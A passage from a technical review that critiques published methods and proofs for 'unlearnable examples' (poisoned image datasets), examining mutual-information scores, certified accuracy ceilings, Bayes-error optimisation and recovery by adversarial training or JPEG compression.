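The training method matters as much as the network. Adversarial training on error-minimising noise raises accuracy from 24.17% to 84.57% but lowers the score slightly, from 0.640 to 0.631. The paper's own poison under adversarial training has the same score, 0.613, as the neural tangent poison under ordinary training, but accuracy is 70.56% with the former and 23.11% with the latter. With JPEG compression, the score for the paper's own poison is 0.073 below that for clean data, and accuracy is 81.35%. Ordinary training on error-minimising noise shows almost the same drop in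 score, 0.072, but accuracy is 24.17%.

Zhu and colleagues interpret these results as support because, within each training method, the more harmful poisons still tend to score lower. That is a fair description of the results for their own poison. Under adversarial training, however, the scores and accuracies for the other poisons vary so little that there is hardly any trend.

A further problem lies in step 4 of the procedure. Averaging within classes leaves out whatever the features reveal about *which* class a picture belongs to. When the class can be read from both sets of features, the full mutual information is

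$$I(Z;Z')=H(Y)+I(Z;Z'\mid Y)$$

and the published derivation loses the term $H(Y)$, worth 3.32 bits for ten equal classes, by dropping a factor of $1/p(y)$. The remaining term asks whether the features of this particular frog before poisoning predict its features afterwards. A network that mapped every frog to one point and every truck to another would score zero on that question and still be a perfect classifier. Since Zhu and colleagues' poison works by making the features of each class alike, a low score for it is partly built in.

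Last-layer retraining gives another check, although it means comparing two papers with separately made poisons and separately trained networks. Error-maximising noise has a lower mutual information score than error-minimising noise (0.587 against 0.640), yet a new head recovers about 70% accuracy from features learned under error-maximising noise and only 40% from those learned under error-minimising noise. For the five poisons in both papers, the ranking from lowest to highest mutual information is almost the same as the ranking from most to least recoverable. If a lower score meant that more information had been lost, the order should be the reverse. Five poisons are too few to establish a rule, but they are enough to rule out that interpretation of the score.

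The theory behind the measure has the same gap. Under Gaussian assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{clean}}\le\mathcal{R}_{\text{poisoned}}-4\,I(Z;Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12\,d(Z,Z')$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected error and $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of features are. This is an upper limit on clean error. Lower mutual information loosens the limit, which allows the error to be high without making it so. With natural logarithms, $4H(Y)$ is 9.2 for ten classes, so inserting the clean score of 0.712 gives a limit above 6 on an error rate that can't exceed 1. The sliced score underestimates the full mutual information, so the theorem might do better with exact values, but the measured ones guarantee nothing.

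The study does show that after ordinary training on a poisoned set, a network treats a clean picture and its poisoned version very differently, and that the larger this difference, the worse the network tends to classify clean pictures. This result describes trained networks, and a test with JPEG compression at quality 20 gives better evidence about the pictures themselves. A ResNet-18 trained on compressed pictures from the study's poison reached 85.26% accuracy, against 86.57% for clean ones. By Fano's inequality, these accuracies guarantee at least 2.25 bits of information about the class for the poisoned pictures and 2.33 bits for the clean ones.

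### Certificates for networks near a chosen one

A guarantee would avoid the problem of untried methods altogether. Wang and colleagues, whose capped recovery attack fine-tuned poisoned networks on clean pictures, wanted an upper limit on the clean accuracy of *any* network trained on a poisoned dataset. They call the ideal quantity true learnability:

$$L(\Theta)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x)=y\big]$$

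where $\Theta$ contains every set of parameters that a learning algorithm might select after seeing the poisoned data. They allow an arbitrary algorithm, and that makes the definition too generous. One permitted algorithm throws the data away and outputs parameters that happen to work. With it included, the maximum is simply the best accuracy the network can have, and it is the same for every poison. A meaningful version has to limit the algorithms.

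Wang and colleagues limit the parameters instead. Their certificate works as follows:

1. Train a network on the poisoned set, adding random noise to its weights during training so that it learns to tolerate such noise. Call its parameters $\hat\theta$.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and measure accuracy on clean test pictures. Repeat this 1,000 times.
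3. Choose a probability $q$ and a radius $\eta$, and compute the stricter probability
$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$
where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
4. Report the accuracy that a share $\bar q$ of the noisy networks don't exceed, with a margin for sampling error.

The stricter probability allows for a shift in the centre of the noise. With $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, it is about 0.994, so the certificate uses one of the highest accuracies among the 1,000 draws. By the theorem, if the centre moves from $\hat\theta$ by any distance up to 1, a network drawn at random around the new centre has an accuracy below the reported one with probability at least 90%.

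Wang and colleagues also designed a poison to lower this ceiling. It is class-wise error-minimising noise, optimised to keep the loss low for many randomly disturbed copies of the source network rather than for one. The reported ceiling on CIFAR-10 is 13.72%, or 14.40% without a −0.68-point adjustment that makes poisons with different starting accuracies easier to compare. The reported ceilings are about 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and about 1.6% on a 100-class ImageNet subset. In a trial on text, they certified a ceiling of 61% for a two-class sentiment task on which the poisoned network scored 52%.

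The proof is sound, but it covers only networks with random noise added to their weights, and a trainer doesn't choose weights at random. Noise with standard deviation 0.8 on each of ResNet-18's parameters moves the network about 2,650 units from the centre, and noise of 0.25 moves it about 830 units. Moving the centre by 1 unit is tiny in comparison. Two networks trained separately on this poison are probably only about 33 units apart.

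Wang and colleagues conclude that the certificate covers networks from other training runs, because such networks typically differ by only 0.01 per parameter, well inside the range of the noise. But being in range on every parameter is not enough. Nearly all draws with noise of 0.25 land within a unit or so of 830 from $\hat\theta$, so the sampling practically never produces a network as close to $\hat\theta$ as another trained one. Even if it did, the guarantee allows up to 10% of draws to exceed the ceiling, and the networks a trainer would want could all be among them.

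A simple and useful control would be to train a network on clean data with the same noise-tolerant recipe and certify it too. If heavy noise also ruins most copies of this network, a ceiling near 10% has little to do with the poison. The published tables compare poisons with one another and don't include this baseline.

Other results for the same poison show that the ceiling does little to restrict a trainer. Adversarial training on only the poisoned pictures reached 85.03%, against 84.97% on clean pictures. Fast AutoAugment, an augmentation method, reached 35.33%. The recovery attack also worked on an ordinarily trained network, though not on the noise-tolerant one at the centre of the certificate. These results don't contradict the theorem, which the paper describes as a first step. The paper also acknowledges a gap between the certified figure and true learnability, and here that gap is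 about 70 points.

*UTOPIA* (2026) derives a certificate for tabular data, such as customer records, from the course of training. It assumes that the clean signal and the poison lie in perpendicular subspaces, and proves a limit on how large the weights for the clean signal can grow. This limit gives an upper bound on the expected clean accuracy of a classifier averaged over random changes to its weights.

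The assumption that makes the proof possible also offers the trainer a way out. If $P$ projects onto the clean subspace and a poisoned record is $x_c+x_p$, then

$$P(x_c+x_p)=x_c$$

and the clean signal comes back without loss. The trainer has to find the subspace first, but the certificate relies on an imbalance in strength between the two signals, and a very strong poison signal should be easy to find. Under this assumption, then, the theorem describes a dataset that still contains all of its information.

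### Raising the Bayes error

Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, one that knows the true probability of each class for every input:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\Big]$$

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a given distribution, however it is trained. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore choose perturbations that increase this error. They argue that the perturbed data is harder to learn from, whatever algorithm the trainer uses.

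Since nobody knows the true probabilities, they estimate them from neighbours. For picture $x_i$, the estimated probability of class $c$ is a weighted share of the other pictures:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[y_j=c]\;s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{k\ne i}s(x_k,x_i)},\qquad s(a,b)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The weight $s$ is large for similar pictures, with similarity measured by the distance between their ResNet-18 features. The owner then changes each picture in small steps that raise the estimated Bayes error, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds 8/255. In practice, this moves pictures closer to those of other classes. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rises from 0.057 to 0.245. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures reached 28.12% accuracy, and four other networks reached between 18% and 31%.

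Bayes error limits accuracy on the distribution where it was measured, here the poisoned pictures, but the trainer cares about accuracy on clean ones. In the one-bit example, adding a perfect shortcut lowers the Bayes error of the training data from 10% to zero, yet the classifier that exploits the shortcut fails on clean data.

Poisoned data can also have a high Bayes error and still support high accuracy on clean data. Suppose 100 cats all have the value −1 on some measurement and 100 dogs all have +1, and the owner moves 40 of each to 0. A classifier can only guess at 0, so it gets 40 of the 200 animals wrong and the Bayes error is 20%. Yet it can still learn from the other 120 animals that negative means cat and positive means dog, a rule that is 100% accurate on clean data.

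So the increase from 0.057 to 0.245 does not mean that clean accuracy is capped at 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues got 74.5% from adversarial training, just below that figure, but the theory does not connect the two numbers.

The estimate itself isn't a true minimum either. For clean CIFAR-10 it is 5.65%, while their own network, trained on clean data, had a test error of 4.88%. A classifier can't beat the real Bayes error, so the estimate must be too high. The method works very well in one dimension, where it gave 0.1426 for a problem with an exact answer of 0.1427. In many dimensions it has little to go on. Their convergence theorem bounds the error by terms that include

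$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma^{d}}}$$

for $n$ pictures and $d$ features. With 512 features and a kernel width $\sigma$ of 0.5, dividing by $\sigma^{d/2}$ multiplies the bound by $2^{256}$, and 50,000 pictures make no impression on that.

The real Bayes error can't have risen to 24.5%, because the perturbations are too faint to stop people recognising the pictures. The best possible classifier is at least as good as a person, so the Bayes error of the poisoned set is no higher than the human error rate on it. The estimate rose because the classes overlapped more in one network's features, and a trainer can use a different network.

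The word "provably" in the title therefore applies only to a narrow result. The theorem shows that, with small enough steps, the *estimated* Bayes error after the procedure is at least as high as before. The paper's own experiments contradict the claim that this holds back every training algorithm, since changing the algorithm raises accuracy from 28.12% to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe the higher figure as 21.5 points below the accuracy from training on the original pictures, but they seem to be comparing it with ordinary training. Adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 gives 85% to 87% in other papers, so the poison probably accounts for 11 to 13 of those points, which is still a larger drop than most poisons cause.

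### A poison that harms a trainer who has clean data

Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised accuracy slightly, to 92.51%, in line with other mixing experiments, but adding it with the paper's new poison lowered accuracy to 69.68%.

A trainer with 25,000 clean pictures would lose more than 21 points by including the poisoned ones. Averaged over several proportions of poisoned pictures, accuracy was 8 points lower than with error-minimising noise and 9 points lower than with the entangled-features poison. Other poisons hardly cause such a loss. Li and colleagues report that their poison lowered accuracy slightly below the clean result when 10% to 30% of the pictures carried it.

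The one-bit example suggests that the information is still in the clean pictures, although this result makes it look removed. Suppose a training set has no shortcut, and half its items have the untouched feature, which matches the label 90% of the time, while the other half have the reversed feature, which matches it 10% of the time. Over the whole set, the two halves cancel out, so the feature matches the label half the time and carries 0 bits about it. With one extra bit per item to identify which half it came from, the feature provides 0.531 bits about the label for every item.

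Something similar may happen with the new poison, since it moves pictures towards other classes. With most poisons, a network can use the shortcut for the poisoned pictures and learn the rest from the clean ones. If the new perturbations offer no shortcut, the network has to fit contradictory examples with one set of features. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a trainer who can tell poisoned pictures from clean ones, even imperfectly, would recover most of the lost accuracy by giving the suspicious ones less weight. In any case, someone who discards the poisoned half can still reach 91.16%.

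This property may be more valuable to a data owner than low accuracy on a fully poisoned set, because real datasets mix many sources. Only one paper has reported it so far, and applying the obvious countermeasures, adversarial training or compression, to the mixture would show how robust it is.

### What a faint perturbation cannot rule out

A general argument makes it doubtful that anyone will prove that perturbations of this kind remove learnable information. Let $f^*$ be a rule that gives a picture and its poisoned version the same answer, as a person does when the change is too faint to notice. Then $f^*$ is as accurate on the poisoned pictures as on the clean ones. If it classifies 95% of the clean pictures correctly, it also matches 95% of the labels in the poisoned training set.

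The correct rule therefore still fits the poisoned data, and no perturbation within the budget can change that. The owner can only add competing rules that fit as well or better and are easier for a network to learn. A proof that a poison works must show which rule a trainer's network will learn, and it applies only to trainers that meet its assumptions.

A strong result about poisons could resemble those in cryptography. Encryption leaves the information in a message but makes it useless to anyone with limited computing power. A comparable theorem for a poison would show that every efficient training procedure learns the wrong rule. One successful procedure would refute such a claim, and adversarial training or JPEG compression already does so for most published poisons. No published method recovers much from a few recent ones, such as FUSE on ImageNet pictures, but this does not prove that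 no such method exists.

The argument holds only if the perturbation leaves people's answers unchanged. Removal is easy to prove when two different clean pictures can become the same published picture, which may happen if the owner blurs pictures heavily or hides part of each. But the owner then loses what made unlearnable data attractive, which is that the pictures still look right.
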